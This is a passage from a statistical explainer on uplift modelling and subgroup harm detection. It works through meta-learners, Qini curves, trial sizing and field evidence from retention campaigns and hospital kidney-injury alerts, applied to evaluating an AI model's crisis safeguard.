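If both models are accurate, a distressed user who gets the safeguard and does well has an imputed effect of 1 − 0.30 = +0.70, and one who does badly has 0 − 0.30 = −0.30. One in five does well, so the average is

0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × (−0.30) = −0.10

This is the true uplift of −10 points. Held-out distressed users have imputed effects of −0.80 if they do well and +0.20 if they do badly. Since 30% do well, these also average −0.10. No single imputed effect shows that a user was harmed, since someone with a value of −0.30 could be a sleeping dog or a lost cause.

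Next, the analyst fits a model that predicts the imputed effects from users' features, separately in each arm. The one fitted to users with the safeguard gives τ̂₁(x), and the one fitted to held-out users gives τ̂₀(x). The final estimate is a weighted average of the two:

τ̂(x) = g(x) τ̂₀(x) + (1 − g(x)) τ̂₁(x)

Künzel and colleagues recommend setting g(x) to the probability that a user with features x gets the treatment, which is 0.95 here. This puts 95% of the weight on the model fitted to the held-out users, though they are only 5% of the total, because their imputed effects rely on the safeguard-arm model, which was fitted to 9,500 users. The imputed effects of everyone else rely on the control model, which was fitted to only 500.

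The coarse control model that misled the T-learner shows why the weighting matters. With m̂₀ at 70% for everyone, the imputed effects of distressed users with the safeguard average −0.50, so τ̂₁ repeats the T-learner's mistake. The held-out users' effects do not involve m̂₀ at all, and they still average −0.10. The estimate for distressed users is therefore

0.95 × (−10) + 0.05 × (−50) = −12 points

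| Method | Distressed users | Everyone else | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True uplift | −10 | +4 | +1.2 |
| S-learner that drops the safeguard | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T-learner with a coarse control model | −50 | +14 | +1.2 |
| X-learner with the same control model | −12 | +4.5 | +1.2 |

The X-learner also passes the harder test. If the safeguard had raised the rate among distressed users from 30% to 40%, a true effect of +10 points, the X-learner's estimate would have been +8, whereas the T-learner's was −30.

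This works only if the model of the held-out users' imputed effects can tell the two groups apart. If that model also couldn't form groups smaller than 150, it would give everyone +1.2, and the final estimate for distressed users would shrink to −1.4 points. The X-learner therefore depends on uplift being simpler than the outcomes, so that a simple model can estimate it from few users. For example, wellbeing might depend on dozens of things while the effect of a referral depends on two or three. Künzel and colleagues prove that if uplift is a linear function of the features and the large arm is large enough, the X-learner's squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the size of the small arm. The T-learner's squared error may shrink only in proportion to n^(−2/3), even with a single feature, so cutting it tenfold would take about 32 times as many held-out users instead of ten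 times as many.

They also applied the method to a large experiment on voting in Michigan in 2006. About 38,000 people received a letter that listed their own and their neighbours' voting records and promised an update after the election, while 191,000 others received nothing. The letter raised turnout by 8.1 percentage points on average. But the X-learner estimated a negative effect for a small number of people who had voted in only one of five earlier elections, which suggests a backlash. The S- and T-learners gave similar estimates, since the experiment had many participants and only seven features. When the researchers simulated smaller samples from the same data, the X-learner was the most accurate and the T-learner the least.

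### A simulated AI feature

A tutorial on freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, applies the T- and X-learners to simulated data on 50,000 users of office software who can switch on AI summaries. The outcome is whether a user completes a task, and the simulation builds in an average benefit of about 8 percentage points. Users choose whether to switch the summaries on, and 65% of heavy users do, compared with 12% of light users. Heavy users complete more tasks anyway, so a raw comparison overstates the benefit at 21 points. With engagement and one other feature as inputs, both learners estimate gains of 9.5 points for light users, 7.4 for medium users and 6.7 for heavy users.

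The tutorial warns that a feature with a positive average effect can disrupt some users, but its simulation contains no such group, since every tier of users gains. Its suggested policy gives the summaries only to users with an estimated gain of at least 8.5 points, all of whom are light users. By the tutorial's estimates, withholding the summaries from the other 22,797 users would mean about 1,600 fewer people completing the task. Withholding could make sense for a feature that is expensive to run, but not for a cheap safeguard.

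The code also swaps the X-learner's two weights, giving more influence to the model that relies on the smaller arm. The swap does not affect the results, because every step uses ordinary linear regression on the same features, which makes the X-learner's estimates equal the T-learner's whatever the weights. With the coarse control model in the invented example, the swap would change the estimate for distressed users from −12 to −48 points.

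### Doubly robust learners and causal forests

A doubly robust learner starts from the T-learner's estimate and corrects it with the outcomes that users actually had. With e(x) for the probability of getting the safeguard, it computes for each user

ψᵢ = m̂₁(Xᵢ) − m̂₀(Xᵢ) + Tᵢ (Yᵢ − m̂₁(Xᵢ)) / e(Xᵢ) − (1 − Tᵢ)(Yᵢ − m̂₀(Xᵢ)) / (1 − e(Xᵢ))

and then fits a model that predicts ψ from the features. The name refers to its having two chances to be right: in large samples, it needs either good outcome models or correct treatment probabilities. *A Variance-Based Test for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) gives a sharper version, in which the errors of the two parts matter only through their product. In a randomised trial the company knows the probabilities, so that product is zero. With the coarse control model from before, ψ averages exactly −0.10 over all distressed users, even though the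 T-learner's starting estimate was −0.50. The price is instability. Dividing by 1 − e(x), or 0.05, gives a value of −6.5 to each held-out distressed user who does well and +13.5 to each who does badly, so a few people can swing the result.

A causal forest adapts the decision tree to find differences in uplift instead of differences in outcome, and averages many such trees. In the usual "honest" version, one part of the data decides where each tree splits and another part supplies the estimates. This makes it possible to give each estimate a confidence interval, which helps in judging whether an effect is really below zero. However, forests can favour some features over others. In the simulations of *Using Individualized Treatment Effects to Assess Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025), a causal forest strongly favoured features measured on a continuous scale. In three scenarios where no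 feature affected the size of the effect, it never picked a categorical feature as the most important in 500 runs. It also did less well than other methods when categorical features did affect the size of the effect. A causal forest may therefore understate the importance of distress if a safety team records it as a yes-or-no flag.

### Which learner does best

No learner is the most accurate in every setting, and researchers can't directly check which one came closest in a real trial. Curth and van der Schaar (2021) point out in *Nonparametric Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* that this would require knowing the outcome each person would have had in the other arm of the trial. Researchers therefore rely heavily on simulations, where they set the true effects themselves.

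The X-learner did far better than the other methods in one simulation by Künzel and colleagues, where only 1% of people got the treatment and its effect was much simpler than the pattern of outcomes. In Okasa's simulations, as Salditt and colleagues summarise them, the X-learner was preferable at every sample size when one arm held at least 85% of the participants. With a 75/25 split, it was preferable in samples of up to 2,000, and the doubly robust learner was preferable from 8,000 upwards. When the arms were equal, the doubly robust learner and the related R-learner did best. On this evidence, a company with a 5% holdout should start with the X-learner.

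*A Guide to Estimating Conditional Average Treatment Effects in Competing Risks Settings* (Klippert, Friedrich and Pauly, 2026) tested 26 versions of six learners on simulated patients. Most versions became less accurate when only 8% of patients got the treatment. R-learners and some doubly robust learners often estimated the same effect for everyone. If this happened in a trial of a safeguard that helps on average, the estimates would show no sign of a harmed group, just as with the S-learner's zeros.

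*A Large-Scale Empirical Comparison of Meta-Learners and Causal Forests* (Singh, 2026) found a different winner on real data. It compared four methods on 14 million records from the advertising company Criteo, with 85% of customers in the treated arm. The Qini score measures how well a model ranks customers by uplift, and the S-learner scored 0.376, ahead of the X-learner at 0.362 and the T-learner at 0.350. Singh suggests that the S-learner's shrinkage helped because only 4.7% of customers visited the advertiser's site, which makes individual estimates noisy. Another likely reason is that the smaller arm still had well over a million training records, so the X-learner's way of handling a small arm made little difference. A safeguard trial with 500 held-out users is more like the simulations.

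Singh also used a causal forest to look for "confident sleeping dogs", customers whose whole 95% confidence interval for uplift lay below zero. They made up 0.1% of the records, while 98% had intervals that included zero. Uplift is an average over similar customers, so the label refers to harmed groups rather than individuals. The 0.1% is weak evidence even of harmed groups, because about 2.5% of customers would have intervals below zero by chance if the advertising had affected nobody.

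The choice of learner can change which people appear harmed. Salditt and colleagues used five learners to estimate how counselling affected depressive symptoms several years later, using survey data from 3,491 American adolescents, 353 of whom had received counselling. All five estimated that counselling made symptoms slightly worse on average, though the teenagers were not randomly assigned and the researchers offer the analysis only as an illustration. The individual estimates from the T- and X-learners correlated at 0.73. The S-learner's estimates correlated with those of the other learners at 0.07 to 0.17, so a clinic using it would have singled out largely different teenagers.

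*Do Contemporary Causal Inference Models Capture Real-World Heterogeneity?* (2024) tested 16 methods on 43,200 variants of 12 datasets. In 62% of cases, the estimates had a larger squared error than a rule that predicts zero effect for everyone. The variants imitated data without random assignment, which is harder to analyse than data from a trial. Still, methods designed for the same kind of robustness as the doubly robust learner beat the others only 30% of the time. Liang, van der Laan and Alaa (2025) offer a partial explanation in *Hybrid Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*. Subtracting one outcome model's predictions from another's works well when outcomes are simple, but modelling the effect directly works better when the effect is simpler than the outcomes. They propose a learner that uses the data to set the balance between the two approaches.

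Squared error can be a poor guide for finding a harmed group, though. In the invented example, the T-learner's estimates of −50 and +14 have the right signs, but their average squared error is about 12 times that of predicting zero for everyone, which can never find harm. Ranking scores have a similar problem, because adding 15 points to every estimate leaves the order of users unchanged but can make a harmed group seem to gain. A company choosing a learner for a safeguard should run its own simulations, with arms and features like those in its trial, and count how often each method misses a harmed group or reports one that doesn't exist.

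Better data may matter more than the choice of learner. *Fit CATE Once* (2026), which studies interventions that reach different people at different times, derives an upper limit on the probability of estimating an effect with the wrong sign. The limit falls as the effect grows relative to the noise and as more measurements are taken after the intervention begins. Asking users in a trial every week how they are doing could therefore be more informative than asking them once after a month.

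### Sample splitting

Any method that searches many groups for the lowest uplift will find one that looks harmed, even if the safeguard affects none of them. Among 100 groups with no true effect, some will do worse with the safeguard by chance, and the worst result may look alarming. To guard against this, an analyst can randomly divide the users in two, fit the learner to the first half, and use it to predict uplift for the second. The analyst then takes the second-half users with the lowest predicted uplift and compares the outcomes of those who had the safeguard with those who did not. Chance differences in the first half should not carry over to the second.

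*Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) developed this idea into a set of tests. One sorts people into groups by predicted effect and estimates the real average effect in each, and another compares the characteristics of the most and least affected. Because the learner's predictions are used only to sort people, they can be wrong in size and still lead to a harmed group, much as in Liang and Wu's method for bounding the harm rate. Applied to the T-learner's estimate of −50 points, the first test would give a figure close to −10. If the safeguard actually helped distressed users, the same test would show that the predicted harm was wrong. In the counselling data, Salditt and colleagues found an average rise of 2 points on a 27-point symptom scale among the fifth of adolescents with the worst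 predicted effects, and no significant effect for most of the others. They repeated the random division 50 times and reported the median so that the result did not depend on a single split.

Splitting the sample is also useful in the X-learner and the doubly robust learner, which fit one model to the output of another. If both steps use the same people, noise fitted by the first model can carry over into the second. To avoid this, an analyst using cross-fitting fits the outcome models on half the users, computes imputed effects or ψ values for the other half, then swaps the halves so that everyone contributes to the final estimate. Simulations that Salditt and colleagues review suggest that the doubly robust learner is sensitive to how cross-fitting is done, whereas the X-learner usually does best on the full sample. If the X-learner finds a harmed group using the full sample, that group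 still needs testing on other users.

That test is less reliable when the holdout is small. In the invented example, half of the holdout contains 50 distressed users, of whom 15 would typically do well. If only ten did well by chance, the share would be 20%, the same as with the safeguard, and the estimated harm would be zero. Ten or fewer would do well about 8% of the time.

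## Qini curves and the size of trial needed to find harm

An ordinary prediction model is easy to check. If it predicts which users will be doing well after four weeks, an analyst can wait and compare each prediction with what happened. An uplift model predicts the difference between a user's outcome with the safeguard and without it, but each user has only one of those outcomes. Radcliffe and Surry, in *Real-World Uplift Modelling with Significance-Based Uplift Trees*, conclude that scoring such a model person by person "seems doomed to failure", so analysts have to compare groups instead.

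*Improving uplift model evaluation on RCT data* (Bokelmann and Lessmann, 2022) examines a partial way round this, in which the analyst replaces each user's unknown effect with a stand-in. In a trial with equal arms, the stand-in is +2 for a user who got the safeguard and is doing well, −2 for a user who went without it and is doing well, and 0 for anyone doing badly. Among similar users, these values average out to the uplift, so a model with more accurate estimates will tend to have a smaller squared error against them. But the true uplifts in the invented example are only −0.10 and +0.04, so stand-ins of +2 and −2 are nearly all noise. Most analysts check only whether a model puts users in the right order.

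### From a ranking to a curve

The usual tool for this is the Qini curve, a plot of the cumulative gain from treating users in order of predicted uplift. The analyst takes trial participants whom the model has not seen and sorts them from the highest predicted uplift to the lowest. Among the top share φ of users, let N₁ and N₀ be the numbers with and without the safeguard, and S₁ and S₀ the numbers of those who are doing well. The height of the curve at φ is

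g(φ) = S₁ − S₀ × N₁ / N₀

The ratio N₁ / N₀ corrects for unequal arm sizes. Dividing g(φ) by N₁ gives the estimated average effect among the top share φ, so each point on the curve is an ordinary comparison between the two arms.

Suppose that the developers in the invented example run a trial with 10,000 users in each arm, that the results match the true rates exactly, and that the model ranks the distressed users last. The final column shows the expected gain from choosing the same number of users at random.

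| Share of users, highest predicted uplift first | Doing well with the safeguard | Doing well without it | Gain | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3,360 | 3,200 | +160 | +48 |
| 80% | 6,720 | 6,400 | +320 | +96 |
| 90% | 6,920 | 6,700 | +220 | +108 |
| 100% | 7,120 | 7,000 | +120 | +120 |

The curve climbs to +320 once it includes everyone who is not distressed. It then drops by 200 as the distressed users are added, and this drop is the harm to that group.

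The Qini coefficient summarises the curve as the area between it and the random line:

Q = ∫₀¹ [g(φ) − φ g(1)] dφ

In the example, this area is a triangle with a base of 1 and a height of 320 − 96 = 224, so Q = 112. If a company put distressed users first because they are at the highest risk, Q would be −112.

Different authors put the coefficient on different scales. Dividing by the 10,000 users in each arm gives 0.0112. Singh divides the gain by the total gain from treating everyone, which gives 112 / 120, or 0.93. Surry and Radcliffe's *Quality measures for uplift models* describes q₀, which divides the area by the best that any model could achieve if the intervention harmed nobody. That best possible area is ū(1 − ū)/2, where ū is the average effect, and in the example q₀ is about 1.9. The score can exceed 1 because this ranking gains by leaving out people the intervention harms, while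 the benchmark assumes that there are none. Singh's version and q₀ both grow without limit as the average effect approaches zero, so they are a poor choice for a safeguard whose gains and losses nearly cancel.

### What the coefficient hides

With two groups of these sizes, a correct ranking scores 8 for every percentage point of difference between their uplifts, so the 14-point difference here gives 112. A safeguard that helped distressed users by 1 point and everyone else by 15 would also score 112, though it would harm neither group. A safety team therefore needs to look at the curve itself, which falls at the end only if the lowest-ranked users do worse with the safeguard. *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (2021) places the Qini coefficient in a wider family of scores that weight parts of the ranking differently, so a team could also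 choose a score that gives more weight to the lowest-ranked users.

Like other ranking scores, the Qini coefficient ignores whether predictions are too high or too low overall. *UpliftBench* (Li, 2026) shows that this matters in practice. Li compared 12 estimators on data from a job-training experiment, using each to select everyone with a predicted uplift of zero or more for training. A company would follow the same rule if it withheld a safeguard only from users it expected the safeguard to harm. Picking the estimator with the best Qini coefficient worked no better than picking one at random. The resulting failure rate was 14–15% higher than when Li picked the estimator directly for the results of its decisions. Moving the cut-off from zero to a value that worked well on other parts of the data removed 81% of the difference. Li calls the evidence modest because all the comparisons reused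 one sample. The problem disappeared when the task was to treat a fixed share of people, which requires only a ranking.

The Qini coefficient may also work poorly on wellbeing scores, because analysts developed it for yes-or-no outcomes. On a standard benchmark with a continuous outcome and simulated true effects, Li found that an estimator's Qini coefficient had almost no correlation with its accuracy (0.07). A similar score based on average outcomes instead of totals had a correlation of 0.56. The Qini coefficient did track accuracy on two other continuous datasets, and Li could not find a property of the data that predicts when it will fail. A team that measures wellbeing on a scale should at least check whether the Qini coefficient and the average-based score favour the same model.

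Qini curves are also noisy. *Heteroscedasticity-aware stratified sampling to improve uplift modeling* (2024) notes that drawing one essentially means estimating average effects, and shows how much the curve varies across 100 repeats of the same experiment. In the invented trial, the final gain of 120 has a 95% margin of error of about 126, so 20,000 users are not quite enough to establish that the safeguard helps on average. The drop of 200 among distressed users has a margin of only about 53, so the harm would be clearer than the benefit, provided that somebody looked at those users separately.

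A smaller harmed group is much easier to miss. If only 2% of users were distressed, the drop at the end of the curve would be 20 people, while the margin of error on the final gain would be around 110. A perfect ranking would score about 14, so a model that found this group could have nearly the same coefficient as one that missed it. Li ranked estimators on 10,000 advertising records and again on 100,000, and the two orderings were essentially unrelated.

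### Unstable lists and lucky winners

A model with a good Qini coefficient may still pick different people when the data are divided differently. Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti (2026), in *Stability-Aware Uplift Policy Selection for Customer Retention*, tested seven models on the records of 7,043 telephone customers, with simulated offers and responses. They repeated the analysis on 50 random divisions of the data, each time using expected revenue to decide how many customers to contact. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of customers on both divided by the number on either.

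The model with the best average Qini coefficient also earned the most, but its lists of customers to contact had an overlap of only 0.54. The model with the second-best coefficient, a T-learner, had an overlap of 0.32, which means that about half of the customers on one list were missing from the next. Two models with somewhat lower coefficients had higher overlaps, of 0.61 and 0.63. The study looked at customers worth contacting, not at those whom contact would harm, but a safeguard policy built on such a model could have the same problem. Refitting the model might change which users go without the safeguard, even if the users had not changed.

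Pacella and colleagues also tried a version without random assignment, with a monthly contract standing in for the intervention. The model with the best Qini coefficient now lost money on average, while a simple model that did not estimate uplift earned by far the most. *Evaluating Uplift Modeling under Structural Biases* (2026) found that the Qini coefficient ranked models less reliably than scores based on averages when treated and untreated people differed. A Qini curve from ordinary usage logs therefore deserves little trust, because a safeguard that switches on for users who sound distressed creates the same kind of difference.

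Comparing many models can exaggerate harm, just as searching many groups can. For example, 20 models might each pick out a different group as the most harmed by a safeguard that affects nobody. If each group has 300 users per arm and about a quarter of them do well, the share doing well will on average seem to fall by more than 6 percentage points in the worst of the 20 groups. Real models pick overlapping groups, which reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it. The exaggeration is greater in small groups, and *Interpretable subgroup identification across survival and generalized-linear outcomes* (2026) notes that a search for the most extreme effect tends to settle on the smallest groups the analyst allows.

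### Checking the lowest-ranked group on fresh data

To avoid this problem, the analyst splits the sample, as in the previous section, and doesn't use the test users to fit or choose the model. The analyst then reports a confidence interval for the effect in the lowest-ranked group. If the whole interval is below zero, the analyst has found a harmed group. An interval that includes zero does not show that the group is safe, and a wide one provides very little evidence.

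Kou (2026), in *Who Benefits from Telemonitoring?*, studied a national programme in Singapore that gives people with high blood pressure a monitor to use at home. Kou matched 7,278 participants to similar patients outside the programme and found that participants were 5 percentage points more likely to have their blood pressure under control after six months. Kou then ranked a separate set of patients, not used to train the models, by predicted uplift. The programme seemed to raise the rate of control by 19 points in the top tenth and reduce it by 7 points in the bottom tenth, and the Qini curve turned down at the end, as it would if the programme harmed some patients. But the interval for the bottom tenth included zero, and Kou did not claim to have found sleeping dogs. Patients were also not randomly assigned to the programme, so even a clear result might have reflected other differences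 between them.

The lowest-ranked tenth of users may isolate the harm better than the lowest fifth, but it provides half as much data. Surry and Radcliffe report that in many practical cases no tenth of the customers differed clearly from the average, and they had to use fifths or thirds to see any difference. *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) offers a test of whether the groups' actual effects follow the order that the model predicted. If a model fails this test, there is little reason to trust the lowest-ranked group it identifies.

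Repeating the random division, as Salditt and colleagues did, also stops an analyst from redividing the data until the result looks right. Chernozhukov and colleagues take the median of the confidence intervals as well as of the estimates, and adjust the confidence level to allow for the extra uncertainty. A company can avoid the division by naming the group before the trial begins. Medical journals and the US Food and Drug Administration require this for subgroups in drug trials. But Chernozhukov and colleagues note that it wastes whatever the data could have revealed about groups nobody thought of. For a crisis safeguard, distressed users are an obvious group to name in advance, and a model can search for others. Running a new trial after the model has made its predictions is a stricter check, which researchers have applied to hospital alerts.

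### How many users a trial needs

For a yes-or-no outcome and two arms of equal size, a common rule of thumb is

n = 16 p(1 − p) / d²

where n is the number of users per arm, p is the average rate of the outcome across the two arms, and d is the difference that the trial should detect. The 16 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. To detect harm in a particular group, n has to be the number of users from that group. If the group is a fifth of all users and the trial recruits everyone, the whole trial must be five times as large.

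| Harm in the distressed group | Distressed users per arm | All users per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points fewer doing well (30% to 20%) | 300 | 1,500 |
| 2 points fewer doing well (26% to 24%) | 7,500 | 37,500 |
| A rare event rises from 1 to 2 in 10,000 | 240,000 | 1.2 million |

Because the formula squares d, an effect one fifth as large takes 25 times as many users. The last row is the most troubling for crisis safeguards because the most important outcomes, such as suicide attempts, are rare over a few weeks. If a safeguard doubled the rate of such an event among distressed users, a trial with 100,000 users in each arm would probably miss the increase.

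Kou's result was inconclusive because the lowest tenth contained only about 290 patients in total. If about 70% of them had their blood pressure under control, as in the study overall, then by the same formula, detecting a harm of 7 percentage points would take nearly 700 patients with the programme and as many without it.

These figures assume that the trial can identify distressed users exactly. Suppose instead that only half the users in a model's lowest-ranked fifth are distressed. The average uplift in that fifth is then −3 points instead of −10, because the other users gain 4 points each. Detecting this effect would take about 4,400 users per arm from that fifth, or 22,000 per arm in the whole trial, not counting the users whose data was used to fit the model. A company could avoid needing most of these users by asking a few questions about distress at the start.

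An 80% chance of detection may be too low for a safety test, since one trial in five would miss a harm of the size it was designed to find. Raising the chance to 95% increases the multiplier in the sample-size formula from 16 to about 26, so detecting the 10-point harm would require roughly 490 distressed users per arm.

Radcliffe and Surry's rules of thumb, drawn from commercial work, are more demanding. They recommend a control group at least ten times larger for fitting an uplift model than for measuring an average effect. They also recommend that the average effect multiplied by the number of people in each arm be at least 500, which means about 42,000 users per arm for the invented safeguard. The second rule suits marketing better than safeguards, because no trial would be large enough to satisfy it if gains and losses cancelled exactly, however severe the harm to one group. But it is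 a fair warning that finding an unknown harmed group takes far more data than checking a known one.

### Small holdouts and many groups

Companies often prefer a small holdout, so that few people go without the safeguard. Bokelmann and Lessmann show that the variance of the estimates grows in proportion to 1 / (e(1 − e)), where e is the share of users who get the intervention. Moving from an even split to one where 95% of users get the safeguard therefore multiplies the total number of users required by about 5.3. To detect the 10-point harm, the trial would grow from 3,000 users to about 15,800, while the number without the safeguard would fall from 1,500 to about 790. Raising the share above 95% hardly reduces that number further, because the trial needs at least 150 distressed users without the safeguard, however many have it.

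The trial in the previous section, with 10,000 users and a 5% holdout, had only 100 distressed users without the safeguard. If the developers had chosen distressed users in advance as the group to test, they would have had a little over an even chance of detecting the harm. If they had used half of the data to find the group and the other half to test for harm in it, their chance would have been about one in three.

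Analysts can make their estimates somewhat more precise by using a second model to predict each user's outcome from features recorded before the trial, then subtracting the prediction from the actual outcome. This removes variation unrelated to the safeguard, and the estimates stay unbiased as long as each user's prediction comes from a model fitted on other users. Bokelmann and Lessmann's results suggest that this adjustment reduces the number of test users needed by about 10%. In the invented example, knowing who is distressed would reduce the variance of the average effect by about a quarter. It would not make the estimate among distressed users more precise, because they all have the same predicted outcome. The method therefore helps least in groups whose members have similar recorded features.

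Testing many groups again increases the number of users a trial needs. If a safeguard affects nobody and a company tests 20 separate groups at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, here giving 0.25%. To keep the same 80% chance of detecting a 10-point harm, each group would then need about 560 users per arm instead of 300, or about 700 if there were 100 groups. Splitting users into smaller groups increases the trial's size much more than the correction does. If each of the 20 groups is a twentieth of all users, the trial needs more than 11,000 users per arm.

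*Selective randomization inference for subgroup effects with continuous biomarkers* (2025) presents sample splitting and corrections for multiple tests as alternative ways to handle the choice of groups, and notes that the power of the corrections is less clear. A company could also combine the two by applying a lenient threshold in the first trial, where a false alarm would lead only to further testing, and then running a second trial on the few groups that looked harmed. With three such groups, the second trial would need about 400 users per arm in each group after correcting for multiple tests. The company would then not have to withdraw the safeguard from anyone based on a single sample, which could mislead by chance.

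## Field experiments with retention campaigns and hospital alerts

In a retention campaign, a company contacts customers it expects to lose and tries to persuade them to stay. Stochastic Solutions' *Identifying who can be saved and who will be driven away* (2007) describes two such campaigns by mobile phone operators. In the first, 25% of the 20,000 customers contacted left, compared with 30% of a control group of 10,000. The second backfired, with 10% of the million customers contacted leaving, compared with 9% of a control group of 100,000. Chance would hardly ever produce a difference of a whole percentage point between groups this large.

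Stochastic Solutions, a consultancy that sells uplift modelling, ranked the second operator's customers by predicted uplift. Contacting only the top 30% would have cut departures across the whole customer base by one percentage point. Contacting the next 50% as well would have cancelled that gain, and including the bottom 20% raised departures to one percentage point above the level with no campaign. Contact therefore lowered the departure rate by about 3 points in the top group, but raised it by 2 points in the middle group and 5 points in the bottom one.

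A companion paper from Stochastic Solutions describes a European insurer whose campaign reduced departures from 32% to 28%. Contacting only the best 70% of customers would have reduced them by about 5 percentage points instead of 4, which implies that contact raised departures among the other 30% by roughly 3 points. The insurer had assumed that contacting everyone saved the most customers. The consultancy argues that many customers at high risk of leaving are already dissatisfied and remain customers out of inertia, so a phone call can prompt them to act. The call may also annoy them or remind them that their contract is about to end.

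*Customer Savability*, a sales leaflet from the same firm, Stochastic Solutions, states without giving data that retention activity is typically counterproductive for about 30% of the customers whom companies target by their risk of leaving. This cannot be the share of individuals harmed in any of the three campaigns, because at most 28% of contacted customers left for any reason, and at most 10% did at the second operator. The figure makes more sense as the share of customers who belong to harmed groups, though that share depends on the model. At the second operator, 70% of customers seemed to respond badly, but the firm warns that a better model might lower that figure.

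Sleeping dogs may be rarer where customers have nothing to cancel. Seidel, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *Who Let the Dogs Out?*, analysed a fashion brand's data and found a negligible number of them, a finding they limit to certain businesses without contracts. They propose a targeting method that assumes there are no sleeping dogs, and report that it performs well against existing methods. If that assumption is wrong, a retailer loses some sales, but a safety team using the method to look for users harmed by a safeguard would have ruled them out from the start.

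### A warning for doctors

Hospital alerts resemble an assistant's safeguards more closely than retention campaigns do. An alert for acute kidney injury is a short message that software shows automatically when it detects a risk. It is easy to show and seems unlikely to hurt anyone. The main difference from a crisis referral is that a doctor reads the alert, and the doctor's response then helps or harms the patient.

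Acute kidney injury is a sudden drop in the kidneys' ability to filter blood. About 15% of hospital patients develop it. It causes no symptoms, so doctors often miss it, but a blood test can detect it by showing a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. The usual definition is a rise in creatinine of 0.3 milligrams per decilitre within two days or 50% within a week, which software can easily check. In 2014, NHS England ordered its hospitals to run this check in their laboratory systems, according to Xie, Geldsetzer and colleagues in *Effects of nationwide alerting for acute kidney injury* (2025).

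The first randomised trial, published in 2015, took place at the University of Pennsylvania. *A narrative review of the impact of interventions in acute kidney injury* reports that the researchers screened 23,364 adults and assigned 1,201 to alerts and 1,192 to usual care. The system paged the patient's clinician and pharmacist within an hour. Staff treated the two groups much the same, and the alerts did not improve outcomes. The odds of death were 16% higher with alerts, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 19% lower to 68% higher, so the trial did not rule out serious harm.

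In 2018, researchers published an uplift analysis of 2,278 patients from this trial. They trained three uplift models and one ordinary risk model on 70% of the patients, then tested all four on the remaining 30%, roughly 680 people. They measured the largest relative change in each patient's creatinine over three days. The median change was 5.3% lower with alerts than without them among patients with high uplift scores, and 5.3% higher among those with low scores, so the alerts seemed to help the first group and harm the second. All three uplift models distinguished the patients who benefited from those who were harmed, but the risk model did not. *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, a review for children's kidney specialists, explains that the patients likely to benefit were those whose injury developed more slowly, including older patients, women and people with lower creatinine.

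A 5.3% shift in creatinine is small compared with the 50% rise that can trigger an alert, and few patients would notice it. The result also came from one hospital system and one kind of alert. It needed testing in a larger trial with outcomes that matter to patients.

### Six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island

*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reported a trial of 6,030 adults in six hospitals of the Yale New Haven Health System. In the alert group, a pop-up appeared when anyone who could order treatment opened a patient's record. It had an option to add kidney injury to the patient's problem list and a link to a menu of low-risk tests. Clinicians who clicked to agree or disagree with the diagnosis stopped seeing the pop-up for that patient for 48 hours. For the control group, the system logged alerts without showing them.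 It generated 226,316 alerts across both groups over 22 months.

Clinicians noticed the alerts. They recorded kidney injury for 70% of patients in the alert group and 63% in the control group, and ordered intravenous fluids slightly more often in the alert group. But the main outcome (worsening kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days) occurred in 21.3% of patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 1.4 percentage points lower with alerts to 2.7 points higher.

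The results were different at the two non-teaching hospitals. This table gives deaths within 14 days, with the figures for the teaching hospitals calculated by subtraction.

| Hospitals | Patients | Deaths with alerts | Deaths without alerts | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two non-teaching | 765 | 59 of 379 (15.6%) | 33 of 386 (8.6%) | +7.0 |
| Four teaching | 5,265 | 213 of 2,680 (7.9%) | 232 of 2,585 (9.0%) | −1.0 |
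| All six | 6,030 | 272 of 3,059 (8.9%) | 265 of 2,971 (8.9%) | 0.0 |

The death rate rose sharply in a small group and fell slightly in a large one, and the two changes almost exactly cancelled out, much like the gains and losses in the invented example. Taken at face value, the rates imply that between 7.0% and 15.6% of patients in the non-teaching hospitals would have survived the two weeks without an alert but died with one. The decrease in the teaching hospitals is small enough to be due to chance.

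An uplift model that used only patients' medical features would probably have missed the difference between hospitals, because Wilson and colleagues found that patient characteristics did not account for it. The alert's effect was also largely similar across the subgroups they had chosen in advance, which included age, sex and creatinine level. Those same features had distinguished the patients who benefited in the 2018 analysis. Both results can be right, since the alerts and outcomes differed and looking at one feature at a time can miss combinations. Still, the larger trial gives little support to the earlier profile of who benefits. For an AI assistant, the equivalent of the hospital might be the app or the country in which someone uses it, so a safety team should record the setting as well as the user's traits.

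### Chance or harm

Wilson and colleagues consider chance an unlikely explanation for the deaths. If the alerts made no difference in the non-teaching hospitals, a gap this large would occur about three times in a thousand (P = 0.003). The death rate without alerts also matched the 8.6% recorded in the same hospitals two years before the trial, so the alert group's rate was the unusual one. Slightly more patients also died with alerts in the first trial, 7.7% compared with 7.1%, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

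There are reasons to discount the P value of 0.003. The researchers added a test for differences between hospitals to their protocol two months into the trial, before alerts had started at either of the non-teaching hospitals, and they used no data to make that decision. The test gave a borderline P = 0.05 for both the main outcome and deaths. They sorted the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after that. Six hospitals can form 15 different pairs, and the main outcome had three components, so a search could have covered 45 results of this kind. Multiplying 0.003 by 45 gives about 0.14. That correction is too harsh, because the tests overlap and the two non-teaching hospitals are an obvious pair, but it shows how much the strength of the evidence depends on whether the grouping was a natural choice or fitted the data by chance.

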